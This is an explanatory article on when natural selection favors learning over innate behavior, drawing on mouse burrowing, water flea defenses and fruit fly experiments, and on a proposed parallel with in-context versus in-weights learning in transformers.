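# When learning beats hardwired behavior, in evolution and in transformer training

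## Adapting over generations and within a lifetime, in animals and in transformers

Animals adapt to their surroundings in two ways. Over many generations, natural selection changes a population's genes, and with them the bodies and behavior those genes help produce. Within a single life, an individual can adjust by growing differently or by learning, while its genes stay the same. Evolutionary biologists have long asked when selection should favor learning over instinct. Recently, machine learning researchers have asked a similar question about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer can store an answer permanently during training or work it out on the spot from its input. Some researchers have proposed that the biological theory about learning and instinct predicts which of these a transformer will do.

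### A burrow and a helmet

The oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, lives in open country with little plant cover and digs an elaborate burrow. An entrance tunnel leads to a nest chamber, and from there an escape tunnel slopes upward and stops short of the surface. Its sister species, the deer mouse, digs a short, simple burrow with no escape tunnel. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022) reviews the evidence that oldfield mice inherit this behavior. Mice born in the laboratory dig the typical burrow of their species even if they have never touched soil or watched another mouse dig, and oldfield mice do so even when raised by deer mice. Young oldfield mice start digging at 19 days old, before weaning, and their burrows are smaller versions of the adult burrow. Deer mice start at 27 days. In the laboratory, an adult oldfield mouse's burrow averages 40 cm, and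 its entrance tunnel makes up half of that length, compared with about 7 cm for a deer mouse's entrance tunnel.

Crosses between the species support the same conclusion. First-generation hybrids dig like oldfield mice. When researchers mate those hybrids with deer mice, the offspring's burrow lengths vary continuously across the range between the two species, as expected if several genes each had some effect. This kind of argument depends on rearing the animals in a common environment. For example, island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression in the wild, but raising their offspring in the same laboratory showed that the difference had no heritable component. The idea that selection favored the long burrow because it protects mice in open fields is only a plausible hypothesis, and *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* lists measuring the burrow's value in the wild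 among the remaining steps.

Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia*, small crustaceans that live in ponds and lakes, where fish and insect larvae eat them, adapt differently. Ebert (2022) explains in *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution* that the females reproduce mostly without sex, so a researcher can raise any number of genetically identical animals and attribute the differences between them to their conditions. Horstmann, Tollrian and Weiss (2021) did this with a clone of *Daphnia lumholtzi* in *Thwarting predators?*. They kept groups of 20 in one-liter beakers and, for eight hours a day, placed a stickleback in a net cage inside the beaker. The cage kept the fish away from the water fleas but let its chemicals through. The exposed animals grew a pointed helmet, a longer tail spine and projections at the sides of the head that added about 0.2 mm to their width, on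 a body about 1.5 mm long. Animals of the same clone in beakers without a fish did not develop these features. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the cross-shaped outline blocks the mouth of a small fish, and fish spit out the helmeted animals more often.

The response also varies in strength. Tollrian, Duggen and colleagues (2015), in *Density-dependent adjustment of inducible defenses*, raised four species of *Daphnia* in water that contained predators' chemicals but no free predators. The animals grew larger defenses when the chemicals indicated more predators, and smaller ones when more of their own kind were present to share the risk. *D. lumholtzi* detected crowding chemically too, since animals kept at low density in water from a dense culture grew smaller defenses, as crowded animals do. Growing smaller defenses when the risk is lower makes sense if defenses have drawbacks, and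 one known drawback is that defended *Daphnia* are more vulnerable to parasites.

An organism's genotype is all the information it inherits. A cue is anything the organism can detect that carries information about its conditions, such as the chemicals from a fish. Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits or behavior in response to cues. Innate behavior, also called instinctive or hardwired, does not depend on the individual's own experience. Learning is one kind of plasticity. *What are the costs of learning?* defines an animal that learns as one that integrates information from earlier experiences into memory and can adjust its behavior later in life. The water flea's growth of a helmet is plasticity but not learning, because it requires no such memory.

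Gorostiza (2018), in *Does Cognition Have a Role in Plasticity of "Innate Behavior"?*, argues that no behavior is strictly innate or strictly learned, since an animal can learn only with machinery it was born with and experience can modify any behavior to some extent. Even the oldfield mouse digs a shallower burrow in heavy loam than in loose sand, although the length hardly varies. Whether a water flea grows a helmet depends on fish chemicals in the water, but the flea inherits the rule that links the two, so plasticity is itself a product of evolution.

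### How a transformer stores and uses information

A transformer takes in a sequence of items, such as words or images, and assigns a probability to each possible answer, such as each word that could come next. It converts each item into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, in proportions that the network computes from the items themselves. Each step depends on the network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. The context is the input that the transformer processes before it answers. In a chatbot, it includes the conversation so far. Changing the context changes the intermediate numbers, and so possibly the answer, while the weights stay the same.

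The weights start out random, and training sets them. For each training sequence, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. When the task is to label an item, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, q),$$

where *θ* stands for all the weights together, *c* for the context, *q* for the item in question and *y* for its correct label. The loss is zero if the network gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

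$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

Here ∇*L* is the list of slopes, usually averaged over a batch of sequences, and *η* is a small number called the learning rate. A single step barely changes the network. A regularity that holds across many sequences repeatedly pushes the weights the same way, so its effect accumulates, while a fact that is true of only one sequence has little lasting effect. The process is slow. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) measured some of their networks after 400,000 to 500,000 steps.

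In-weights learning (IWL) means storing answers in the weights through these gradual updates. In-context learning (ICL) means using examples in the context to answer, without changing the weights. Whatever a transformer learns by ICL is therefore lost when the next, unrelated sequence begins. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term ICL to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, whose definition also covers performing a new task from written instructions alone. The experiments on how ICL competes with IWL mostly concern the narrower case, in which the context contains worked examples.

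### One sequence, two ways to answer it

To study that competition, researchers need a task that a network can solve by either route. Chan and colleagues built one from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class, and each class is labeled with an arbitrary whole number. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network must predict. In these basic experiments, every class keeps the same label throughout training.

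Suppose that one character looks like a hook and always has the label 412. In one sequence, the hook appears three times in the context, each time in a different person's handwriting and followed by 412. The query is another drawing of a hook. A network that has stored the label for hooks can ignore the context, while one that has stored nothing about hooks can find the earlier images that resemble the query and copy their label. Both answer 412 and have the same loss, so we can't tell from performance on this sequence which method the network used.

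Chan and colleagues called such sequences bursty, because one class appears several times in a short span. Besides the hook, they also included a second character three times, with its own label. Otherwise, the network could succeed by giving the most common label in the context, without looking at the query. The training data also included non-bursty sequences, whose images were drawn at random from the whole collection. The query's class rarely appears in such a context, so a network can usually answer only from its weights.

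After training, or at intervals during it, the researchers test the network on two kinds of sequence, called probes. Only one method works on each kind.

| Sequence | What the context contains | Correct answer | Method that works | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training sequence | The query's class three times, with its usual label | The usual label | ICL or IWL | About 1/1,600 |
| ICL probe | Two classes absent from training, four drawings of each, labeled 0 and 1 at random | The label paired with the query's class in this context | ICL only | 1/2 |
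| IWL probe | Eight different classes from training with their usual labels, none of them the query's class | The usual label | IWL only | About 1/1,600 |

The ICL probe randomly reassigns the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so the weights alone cannot determine which label is right. Scoring considers only the network's outputs for those two labels, so chance is one half. If all 1,600 or so labels counted as possible answers, a network that picked at random between the two labels in the context would be right half the time, which is far above chance, without having matched the query to anything. The probe is limited because its characters are new to the network but the labels 0 and 1 are not.

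The raw scores on the two probes are not comparable because their chance levels differ. An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than guessing on the ICL probe, but on the IWL probe it is 800 times the chance rate and shows that the network has memorized a good part of the collection. A network could also pass both probes or fail both, so it takes experiments to find out whether training produces one ability at the expense of the other.

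The method also works without pictures. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trains a small transformer to predict which token follows another, given four example pairs and a query. The vocabulary has 16 common tokens and 64 rare ones. The ICL probe uses only rare tokens, so the network has to find the relevant pair in the context. The IWL probe uses only common tokens and shuffles the context so that the relevant pair is missing. The network can then use only what its weights store about those tokens.

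### The proposed correspondence

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares updating the weights over many training sequences to evolution, which modifies the genotype over many generations. It compares one context to one lifetime. The finished weights then correspond to the genotype, and the examples in the context correspond to cues. In the paper's example, the form of a *Daphnia* depends on both its fixed genotype and the chemicals in the water, much as a transformer's answer depends on both its fixed weights and the context. On this reading, a label stored in the weights corresponds to the oldfield mouse's burrow.

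A newly initialized transformer cannot do ICL. Weight updates give it the ability to find a matching example and copy that example's label, just as evolution gave the water flea its rule for growing helmets. ICL, the faster process, therefore depends on the same slower weight updates that produce IWL.

Related ideas appeared earlier in research on meta-learning, which trains systems to learn new tasks quickly. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, compared the two nested loops of meta-reinforcement learning to biological adaptation. An inner loop learns within one environment, like an animal during its development. An outer loop tunes the inner one across many environments, like evolution. The comparison is quite close for model-agnostic meta-learning, which *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of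 algorithmic learning* (2025) describes in these terms. This technique trains a set of starting weights on one task for several steps of gradient descent, measures how well the result performs, and discards the trained weights. The outer loop receives only information about how to change the starting weights to improve that performance. Similarly, an animal's genes do not record what it learned, though how well it learned may affect how many offspring it leaves.

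In model-agnostic meta-learning, however, programmers write both loops. Chan and colleagues wrote only one, which trained networks by ordinary gradient descent to predict labels that never changed. That objective did not require the networks to learn from context. ICL still appeared under some conditions, and whether it did depended in large part on the statistics of the training data.

Ku and colleagues compare the function of two systems that adapt to the statistics of their environments. They do not suggest that gradient descent works by the same mechanisms as genes and development. The resemblance in function could be no more than a metaphor, but because ICL depends on training data, we can test whether the conditions that lead selection to favor learning in animals also lead training to produce ICL in transformers. If so, networks should tend to store an answer in their weights when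 it stays right from one training sequence to the next. They should tend to rely on the context when the right answer keeps changing but the examples in the context remain a trustworthy guide to it.

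## When selection favors learning: change, reliability, cost and lifespan

The idea that selection favors learning when the best action keeps changing, but experience remains a good guide to it, grew out of a simpler argument about a world that never changes. If the same action is always best, an animal that inherits it does at least as well as one that has to discover it, and better if discovering it reduces the animal's fitness at all. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, call this the absolute fixity argument. They also consider a world with no pattern, where past and present conditions carry no information about the future. There is nothing to learn in such a world, so an animal that gives up some fitness for the ability to learn gets nothing in return. Learning therefore can't simply be an adaptation to change, because selection favors it no more in a completely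 erratic world than in a static one.

The behavioral ecologist David Stephens (1991), in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning*, addressed this puzzle by separating two kinds of predictability. Persistence between generations is how likely offspring are to meet the same conditions as their parents, and persistence within a lifetime is how likely an animal is to meet the same conditions the next time it acts. Stephens also considered the value of the alternatives, meaning how much an animal gains by choosing well rather than badly. Bergman and Feldman summarize his conclusion as being that learning is advantageous because it lets animals deal with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

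### Change on two timescales

Suppose a bird chooses every day between red and blue berries, and only one color is edible. If a coin toss decides the edible color at the start of each generation, an inherited taste for red is right in half of all generations. A bird that tries both colors on its first day can be right for the rest of its life.

Now suppose the edible color can also change during the bird's life, with a 10 percent chance each day. In the long run, an inherited taste for red is still right on half of all days, while a bird that eats whatever was edible yesterday is right on 90 percent of them. But if a coin toss sets the color every morning, yesterday's color doesn't help predict today's, and the learner does no better than the bird with the inherited taste.

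The inherited preference does equally badly in all three cases. Change on either timescale can make inheritance a poor guide, but learning needs some regularity within a lifetime, because the animal must both gain its experience and use it in that time. That regularity can be a pattern of change. If the edible color alternated strictly from day to day, a bird could always choose correctly by learning the alternation, though it would always be wrong if it ate whatever was edible the day before. Bergman and Feldman discuss learning in this broader sense, as building a representation of the environment and using it to predict what comes next.

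### Fixity against reliability

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, restated the problem in terms of fixity and reliability. Fixity is how often the same action is best from one generation to the next, and reliability is how often an experience points to the best action. High fixity favors an innate response, while high reliability favors learning. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, bred fruit flies for 30 generations and found that the outcome depended on both.

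An invented case shows how the two trade off. An animal chooses between two actions, and the right one pays 1 while the wrong one pays 0. With an innate response, it always takes the action that is most often best, so on average it earns the fixity *f*. A learner follows its experience and earns the reliability *r*, minus a cost *c* for the ability to learn. Learning pays when

$$r - c > f.$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the learner nets 0.8, which beats an innate response if *f* is 0.6 but not if *f* is 0.95. If experience misleads more often, so that *r* is only 0.65, the learner nets 0.55 and loses even when *f* is 0.6. When nothing changes, *f* is 1 and no learner can exceed it. When there is no pattern and each action is equally likely to be best, *f* and *r* are both 0.5, so learning is worse for any *c* above 0.

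This illustration is not Dunlap and Stephens's own model. More detailed simulations confirm the direction of each effect but also reveal conditions that the rule leaves out.

The value of the alternatives is easy to add. If a wrong choice pays *v* instead of 0, learning pays when

$$(r - f)(1 - v) > c.$$

With *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, this holds only if *v* is below about 0.67. If the wrong berry is at least two-thirds as nourishing as the right one, a bird gains nothing by learning the difference, however changeable the berries are.

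Experience can be unreliable because it is noisy or because the world has changed since. A bad berry from a good bush is an example of noise, and averaging over many experiences reduces its effect. If the world doesn't change and each experience is independently right 65 percent of the time, an animal that follows the majority of nine experiences is right 83 percent of the time. The learner that lost with *r* = 0.65 would then win. When the world has changed, averaging over more of the past doesn't help and may make the error worse.

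### Lifespan and a head start

Learning takes time, so its value depends on how often an animal can use what it has learned. Suppose that learning has no cost, that *f* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9, and that a single experience is enough to learn from. A learner with no innate preference has to toss a coin for its first choice, which is right half the time. Over a life of *n* choices it averages

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.9\,(n-1)}{n}.$$

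A learner that makes two choices averages 0.70, below the 0.80 that an innate response earns. The two are equal at four choices, and the learner does better with five or more, averaging 0.86 over ten.

But an animal can combine instinct and learning. A learner that makes its first choice by innate preference and then follows its experience averages 0.85 over two choices and 0.89 over ten. It beats both pure learning and pure instinct at either lifespan, so selection would favor the combination. The innate preference helps a learner most when its life is short.

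This result changes if the ability to learn has a one-time cost. If that cost is half the value of one right choice, the combined strategy beats the innate response only when the animal makes more than six choices in its life. A longer life spreads the cost over more choices. *The importance of life history and population regulation* (2020) reports the same link between lifespan and learning in a model of animals that can either learn for themselves or copy others at a lower cost. The long-lived animals learned for themselves more. Cutting the cost of individual learning from 5 to 1 percent largely removed the effect of lifespan, and raising it to 10 percent strengthened the effect.

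### When a whole generation is wrong together

So far the comparison has used ordinary averages. That is reasonable when each animal meets its own conditions, because in every generation some are lucky and others are not. If a change hits all animals of a generation at once, however, a lineage can't offset its failures with successes elsewhere. Its numbers multiply from one generation to the next, and long-term growth depends on the geometric mean of the yearly or generational growth factors:

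$$G = (w_1 \times w_2 \times \cdots \times w_n)^{1/n},$$

where *w* is the average number of surviving offspring per animal in each generation, assuming for simplicity that the animals reproduce without sex.

Suppose an animal leaves 1.4 offspring when its behavior is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. An innate response that is right in eight generations out of ten gives an ordinary average of 1.16 offspring across generations. Learners are right 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently of one another, so they average 1.28 in every generation. If learning reduces that by 0.18, learners average 1.10, and instinct is better by the ordinary average.

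Over the ten generations, 1,000 animals with the innate response shrink to about 590, because eight factors of 1.4 and two of 0.2 multiply to 0.59, a geometric mean of 0.95 per generation. The same number of learners grows to about 2,590 if nothing limits their population. The learners do better despite their lower average because they avoid the occasional disastrous generation. If animals with the wrong innate response left no offspring at all, one such generation would end the lineage.

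Learners get this protection only if their mistakes are independent. If a misleading cue fools all of them in one generation out of ten, they leave 1.22 offspring in each of the nine good generations and 0.02 in the bad one. The ordinary average is still 1.10, but over the ten generations 1,000 learners dwindle to about 120, far fewer than the animals with the innate response. Reliability therefore depends on whether learners make errors together, as well as on how many they make. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* (2011) describes a related problem, in which the agents best at judging what works in the current environment could lose to less accurate ones because they adapted too closely to the present and failed to track the long-term average.

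### What plasticity costs

The cost *c* stands for several different things. In *Costs and Limits of Phenotypic Plasticity*, DeWitt, Sih and Wilson (1998) separated costs from limits. A plastic organism bears a cost if it ends up with the same trait as a fixed organism but has lower fitness. Any drawbacks of a water flea's helmet are not costs of plasticity, because a flea that always grew one would have them too. A limit prevents an organism from producing the best trait by plastic means, as when its information is unreliable or its response lags behind the cue. In the simple rule, limits lower *r* and costs raise *c*. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* points out that without either, individuals should evolve to be as plastic as possible all the time, even if cues are rare or barely informative.

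DeWitt and colleagues listed five kinds of cost. The examples for learning in the last column are illustrations.

| Kind of cost | What the organism pays for | Example for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Keeping the machinery for sensing and responding | Nerve tissue that holds memories |
| Production | The extra expense of making a trait in response to a cue | Energy spent on forming a memory |
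| Information acquisition | Time, energy and danger while sampling | Trying foods that turn out to be bad |
| Developmental instability | Less precise development | Erratic behavior among animals with the same genes |
| Genetic | Harmful side effects of the genes involved, or of genes inherited along with them | A gene that improves memory but weakens some other trait |

The effect of a cost of plasticity depends partly on when the organism incurs it. The model in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* (2017) includes a cost that lowers survival even when the organism doesn't use its plasticity, such as the upkeep of sensory machinery. This kind of cost leads to selection against plasticity after the environment stops changing, which a cost incurred only during use would not do. The cost can also depend on when information arrives. In the model in *Compensatory Development and Costs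 of Plasticity*, an animal that must speed up its growth to meet a deadline incurs a higher cost the later it gets a reliable cue, and the extra cost grows without bound as the deadline approaches.

Studies have rarely found these costs in real organisms, and the ones they found were rather mild, according to *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* (2020). If *c* is often close to zero, whether selection favors instinct or learning depends mostly on *r*, *f* and how long learning takes.

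### Easy to learn is not the same as worth learning

In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) compared several models of the evolution of learning and showed that the models define change quite differently. These differences explain some apparent disagreements, such as the finding that learning works best when little changes over time, which seems to contradict the whole theory.

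It comes from Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, who simulated animals that feed in separate patches. A forager gradually uses up its patch and leaves once the time it needs to find another unit of food exceeds a threshold. Some foragers inherit a threshold that stays the same all season. Learners inherit only a starting value, *τ*, and revise it after each patch:

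$$\tau_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\tau_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,T.$$

Here *T* is the average time per unit of food in the latest patch, counting the journey there, and *α* is the weight that the learner gives to recent experience. Eliassen and colleagues chose the inherited values that gave each type the most food, then compared 2,000 foragers of each type over a season of 4,000 time steps. They didn't have to assume a penalty for learning, because learners traveled more to sample patches and couldn't eat while traveling.

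Learners came closest to foragers with perfect information when food turned up at a steady rate, patches were alike and the season brought little change. But an inherited threshold also did well under those conditions. When nothing changed over the season, learners got no more food than foragers using an inherited threshold. Their advantage was largest when the habitat grew richer through the season. Every generation met the same seasonal trend, so all of this change took place within a lifetime.

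Learning was not worthwhile when food declined through the season, though, because learners had to do most of their sampling early, when time was most valuable. Noise also worked against them. In an example from Eliassen and colleagues, an arctic fox that comes across a dead reindeer learns very little from it about where to find the next one. On a bird cliff a few months later, the same fox eats often, and its successes may vary more regularly. When finds in the model were very erratic, foragers that judged a patch by their finds did worse than foragers that stayed for a fixed time.

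The best value of *α* also varied. Rapid change favored a large *α*, which made the learner forget outdated experience quickly, while random variation in what the learner found and differences between patches favored a small *α*, which made it average over more of the past.

### How far the world moves, and how fast genes follow

In the simple rule, an inherited action is either right or wrong, and the genes stay the same after the environment changes. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, relaxed both assumptions. Each of their 1,000 simulated animals inherits a small network that predicts the quality of food from a cue such as color. At the start of life, the animal samples foods one at a time and adjusts four of the network's connections in proportion to the error in its prediction. For the rest of its life, it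 picks the most promising of five foods at each step. The best cue can change between generations but not within one, and the only drawback of learning is lost feeding time.

An animal that chose at random would get about 41 percent of the energy in the best food on offer. When the best cue moved a long way every generation, animals that couldn't learn did no better than chance. When it moved a little once every 100 generations, the animals that couldn't learn chose as well as the learners and ate more, because they spent no time learning. Their inherited predictions remained nearly right after a small shift, and selection had plenty of time to correct them.

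This is a reason to measure fixity from one generation to the next rather than over a population's whole history. If one action is best for 100 generations and another for the next 100, each is best only half the time in the long run. Yet the best action for an offspring is almost always the same as it was for its parents, so hardwired behavior can evolve to match it. When the length of the learning period could also evolve, it shrank toward zero if changes were small and rare. When changes came every generation, the median length was about 17 samples. The pattern of change affected whether learning evolved, but where it did, the length of the period hardly depended on how often or how far the best cue moved.

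A shorter life made learning less likely to evolve. Twenty samples take up 4 percent of a 500-step life but 40 percent of a 50-step life. When short-lived animals did evolve learning, they took fewer samples but spent a larger share of their lives on sampling. The two earlier models that Kozielska and Weissing discuss gave conflicting results. In one, shorter-lived animals should likewise invest less in learning, but in the other, investment was greatest at short and intermediate lifespans.

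More harmful mistakes didn't always favor learning, either. When only a narrow range of cues marked good food, mistakes did more harm, but learning evolved less easily because most samples were of nearly worthless food and provided little information about which cues marked the good food.

### Too many answers to inherit

In all of these models, something has to change during or between lifetimes. Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, showed that learning can evolve even if the right response to each stimulus never changes. An animal in their model may meet *N* different stimuli, such as foods and predators, but can store only *m* responses. Each stored response can be either innate and permanent or learned and later forgotten. Stimuli come in blocks of *B*, as when an animal visits a particular feeding place, and at each step a new block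 is drawn with probability *s*.

The question is whether an animal with one slot for learning can spread among animals whose slots are all innate. It can if

$$\left(\frac{s}{N} + \frac{1-s}{B}\right)(N - m + 1)(\pi_L - \pi_U) > \pi_C - \pi_U.$$

The first bracket is the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row. A single learning slot is useful only when this happens. The second is the number of stimuli for which the animal has no innate response. The payoffs are *π*<sub>C</sub> for the correct response, *π*<sub>L</sub> for a learned response, which may be imperfect, and *π*<sub>U</sub> for a guess. The right side is therefore what the animal loses on the one stimulus it no longer handles by instinct.

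Suppose there are 20 slots and the payoffs are 10, 5.5 and 1 (among the values Dridi and Lehmann used), each block has 20 stimuli, and the chance of a new block at each step is 10 percent. The right side is then 9. With 40 stimuli in the world, the left side is about 4.5 and learning can't spread. With 400, it is about 78 and learning spreads easily, even though the payoff of a learned response is barely half that of an innate one. Learning still needs regularity within a lifetime to spread. If all 400 stimuli are mixed together in a single block, the left side falls to about 4.3, because the animal has usually forgotten a stimulus by the time it recurs.

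When learned responses are nearly as good as innate ones, the best allocation in the model can include no innate responses. Animals born as blank slates arguably don't exist, so Dridi and Lehmann infer that something prevents learning in real animals from becoming or staying that efficient.

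## Evolving learning in fruit flies

Testing the theory directly requires animals that breed quickly and control over how their environment changes. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* can produce a new generation every two weeks and learn to associate a smell with a bad taste. Researchers can expose separate populations to different conditions for dozens of generations and then compare how well the descendants learn.

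### Orange, pineapple and quinine

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki published such an experiment in 2002, and *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes it in full. From the descendants of 2,000 flies caught in Basel, Switzerland, they set up eight populations to select for learning and eight controls. In every generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid, and they laid less than 2 percent of their eggs on it. The researchers replaced both dishes with fresh ones without quinine after three hours, and again after six. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs that the flies laid in the last three hours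 on the flavor that had not been bitter.

Quinine made pineapple bitter in odd-numbered generations and orange bitter in even-numbered ones. An inherited preference for either fruit was therefore right only half the time, while the quinine always marked the wrong fruit. In the theory's terms, fixity was low and reliability was perfect. The control populations went through the same alternation without quinine, so they had no information about which fruit would count. All larvae grew up on the same cornmeal food, so they couldn't get used to either fruit before the test.

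In ordinary artificial selection, a breeder keeps the best learners, so learning spreads even if it harms the animals in other ways. Here, a female had more offspring in the next generation if she laid more eggs on the right fruit. She could also do this without learning, by laying more eggs on both fruits. If good learners had laid far fewer eggs overall, selection would have worked against them. Learning could therefore spread only if it did more good than harm under these conditions.

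At first, the quinine had no effect on where the flies laid their eggs later in the day. From generation 15 on, in the three hours after the quinine was gone, the selected flies consistently laid a larger share of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. From generation 17, they did so in the last three hours too. Mery estimates that by generation 23, better learning gave the selected flies a 15 percent advantage in geometric mean fitness under this regime, assuming that a fly's contribution to the next generation was proportional to its share of eggs on the right fruit.

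In generation 27, an insecticide accident wiped out one selected and one control population and reduced another to about 20 adults. The researchers suspended selection until generation 32 to let the flies recover, and the selected populations lost some of their gains. They improved more slowly afterward, probably because they had lost genetic variation. The published results cover 51 generations.

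### Faster learning and longer memory

The selected flies could have become better at choosing the right fruit without becoming better learners, for example by evolving a sharper sense of smell or a stronger dislike of quinine. To test this, Mery and Kawecki compared five selected and five control populations after more controlled training. Flies spent 45 minutes in an empty vial and then 45 minutes with bitter jelly, up to seven times. Mery and Kawecki also tested the surviving populations with two unfamiliar fruits.

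| Measurement | Selected flies | Control flies |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest training that clearly changed where they laid eggs | 45 minutes | 135 minutes to avoid pineapple, 225 to avoid orange |
| Response after 315 minutes of training | Almost the same as the controls | Almost the same as the selected flies |
| Memory of 225 minutes of training | Still detectable after 3 hours | No longer detectable after 2 hours |
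| Share of eggs on tomato rather than apple, without training | About 72 percent | About 72 percent |
| Response to bitter apple or tomato in the original three-hour training | Clear | Not detectable |

The selected flies had evolved faster learning and better memory. The controls could learn too, but they needed three to five times as much training. Both groups eventually reached the same response, so the quinine was probably no more effective as a punishment for the selected flies. The selected flies were also no more responsive to weak smells or tastes, since both groups reacted alike to juice diluted by up to 256 times. Without training, both groups had the same preferences, so there was no sign that the selected flies' innate preferences had changed or that they were better at telling the fruits apart. Mery adds that a firm conclusion about this ability would require a different kind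 of test.

The selected flies also learned better in a task that involved neither fruit nor egg-laying. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes a test in which flies smell one odor while a machine shakes their tube violently, then a second odor without shaking. Afterward, the flies choose between the two in a T-shaped maze. The selected flies were substantially better at avoiding the odor paired with shaking. After several spaced training sessions, they also remembered it better 24 hours later, though a memory of about six hours had been enough during selection.

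Selection for learning doesn't always succeed. Kawecki reports that another experiment tried to breed flies that were better at avoiding an odor paired with shaking, but the flies did not improve. Some populations, however, have evolved better learning for reasons unrelated to fruit. Males' ability to recognize females that will not mate is partly learned. After 21 generations, males learned this better in populations where the sexes spent two weeks together each generation than in those where they spent only 18 hours together. Zimmer (2014) described a related experiment by Hollis and Kawecki, in which flies from monogamous populations were much more likely than those from polygamous ones to walk toward an odor they should have learned to avoid. Competition for mates may therefore favor learning too.

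### Varying fixity and reliability separately

The 2002 experiment showed that learning can evolve when fixity is low and reliability is high. It didn't show that both conditions are necessary, because the selected and control populations differed in whether they encountered quinine, and the right fruit changed equally often for both. In a later experiment, Mery found that learning ability evolved even when the same fruit was right in every generation, possibly because the flies' inherited preference was still far from perfect and learning could improve their choices.

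Dunlap and Stephens addressed this gap by varying fixity and reliability independently to test predictions they had derived from a mathematical model. Dunlap reports that after 30 generations, the interaction between the two variables determined where learning evolved and where non-learning did. The effect of each variable depended on the level of the other, so we can't predict whether learning will evolve from the rate of change alone or from the quality of experience alone.

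The simple rule that selection favors learning when *r* − *c* > *f* implies an interaction of this kind, so the result supports the theory's main claim. It is weaker evidence about exactly where the boundary between learning and instinct lies, because the boundary depends on *c*, which can differ between populations and with the amount of food. Flies also start an experiment with some ability to learn and some innate preferences, and when *r* − *c* is close to *f*, 30 generations may not be enough for selection to clearly favor one over the other.

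### Selection for learning from smell or from color

Animals learn some associations more easily than others, which psychologists call prepared learning. In a 1966 experiment, rats learned to avoid a sweet drink if it was followed by sickness, but not if it was followed by an electric shock to the feet. A plausible explanation is that, in the wild, what a rat eats predicts sickness better than it predicts foot pain. But being plausible after the fact doesn't show that past reliability produced the difference. In a University of Missouri–St. Louis interview (UMSL 2014), Dunlap said that explanations of prepared learning before her work with Stephens had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking."

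They created such a past in the laboratory and published the experiment in 2014 as *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired an unpleasant taste with a color or an odor for dozens of generations. They used a full factorial design, combining every level of odor reliability with every level of color reliability, so they could separate the effects of the two.

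After 40 generations, the flies had evolved as the theory predicts. Dunlap-Lehtilä found that flies from environments with reliable odors learned better about odor than about color, while those from environments with reliable colors learned better about color. Selection had changed what the flies learned from most readily, as well as whether they learned.

The same environment can favor learning about one kind of cue and ignoring another, because cues differ in reliability. A single reliability value for the whole environment can hide these differences. Suppose odor indicates the better place to lay eggs 90 percent of the time and color only 50 percent. A fly that learns mainly from odor will avoid mistakes made by a fly that gives both cues equal weight.

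This can be reconciled with the results of Mery and Kawecki, whose selected flies also learned better in a very different task. Those flies had evolved in darkness, where color was useless. In the new task, the punishment changed from a bitter taste to violent shaking, but the cue that predicted it was still an odor. Selection could have improved learning about odors in general in their experiment, and shifted the balance between odor and color in the other.

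### What better learning cost the flies

Biologists have rarely found disadvantages of plasticity in real organisms, but Mery and Kawecki found two in their selected flies. The first affects a fly even if it never learns anything. They measured it in generation 37 by making larvae compete for food. In each vial, they put ten eggs from a selected or control population and ten from a standard laboratory strain, whose white eyes let them tell the adult survivors apart.

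When food was plentiful, larvae from the selected and control populations did equally well. According to Kawecki, when food was scarce, control flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors in their vials, compared with only about 55 percent for the selected flies. This is a large difference, especially since the white-eyed strain should be a rather poor competitor.

Inbreeding in the small selected populations could have weakened the larvae in the same way. Mery tested this by crossing different selected populations, which should have restored much of any vigor lost to inbreeding. The offspring competed just as poorly. The most likely explanation is that some genes that improve learning also harm the larvae, perhaps by diverting resources to the nervous system. A less likely explanation is that the harm comes from separate genes located close to the learning genes on the chromosome.

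During the selection experiment, the larvae had plenty of food, so competing poorly for it probably did little to limit the evolution of better learning. In nature, many larvae crowd onto small patches of rotting fruit, where a weak competitor may not survive. This could explain why wild flies have not already evolved the better learning that laboratory flies evolved in a few dozen generations.

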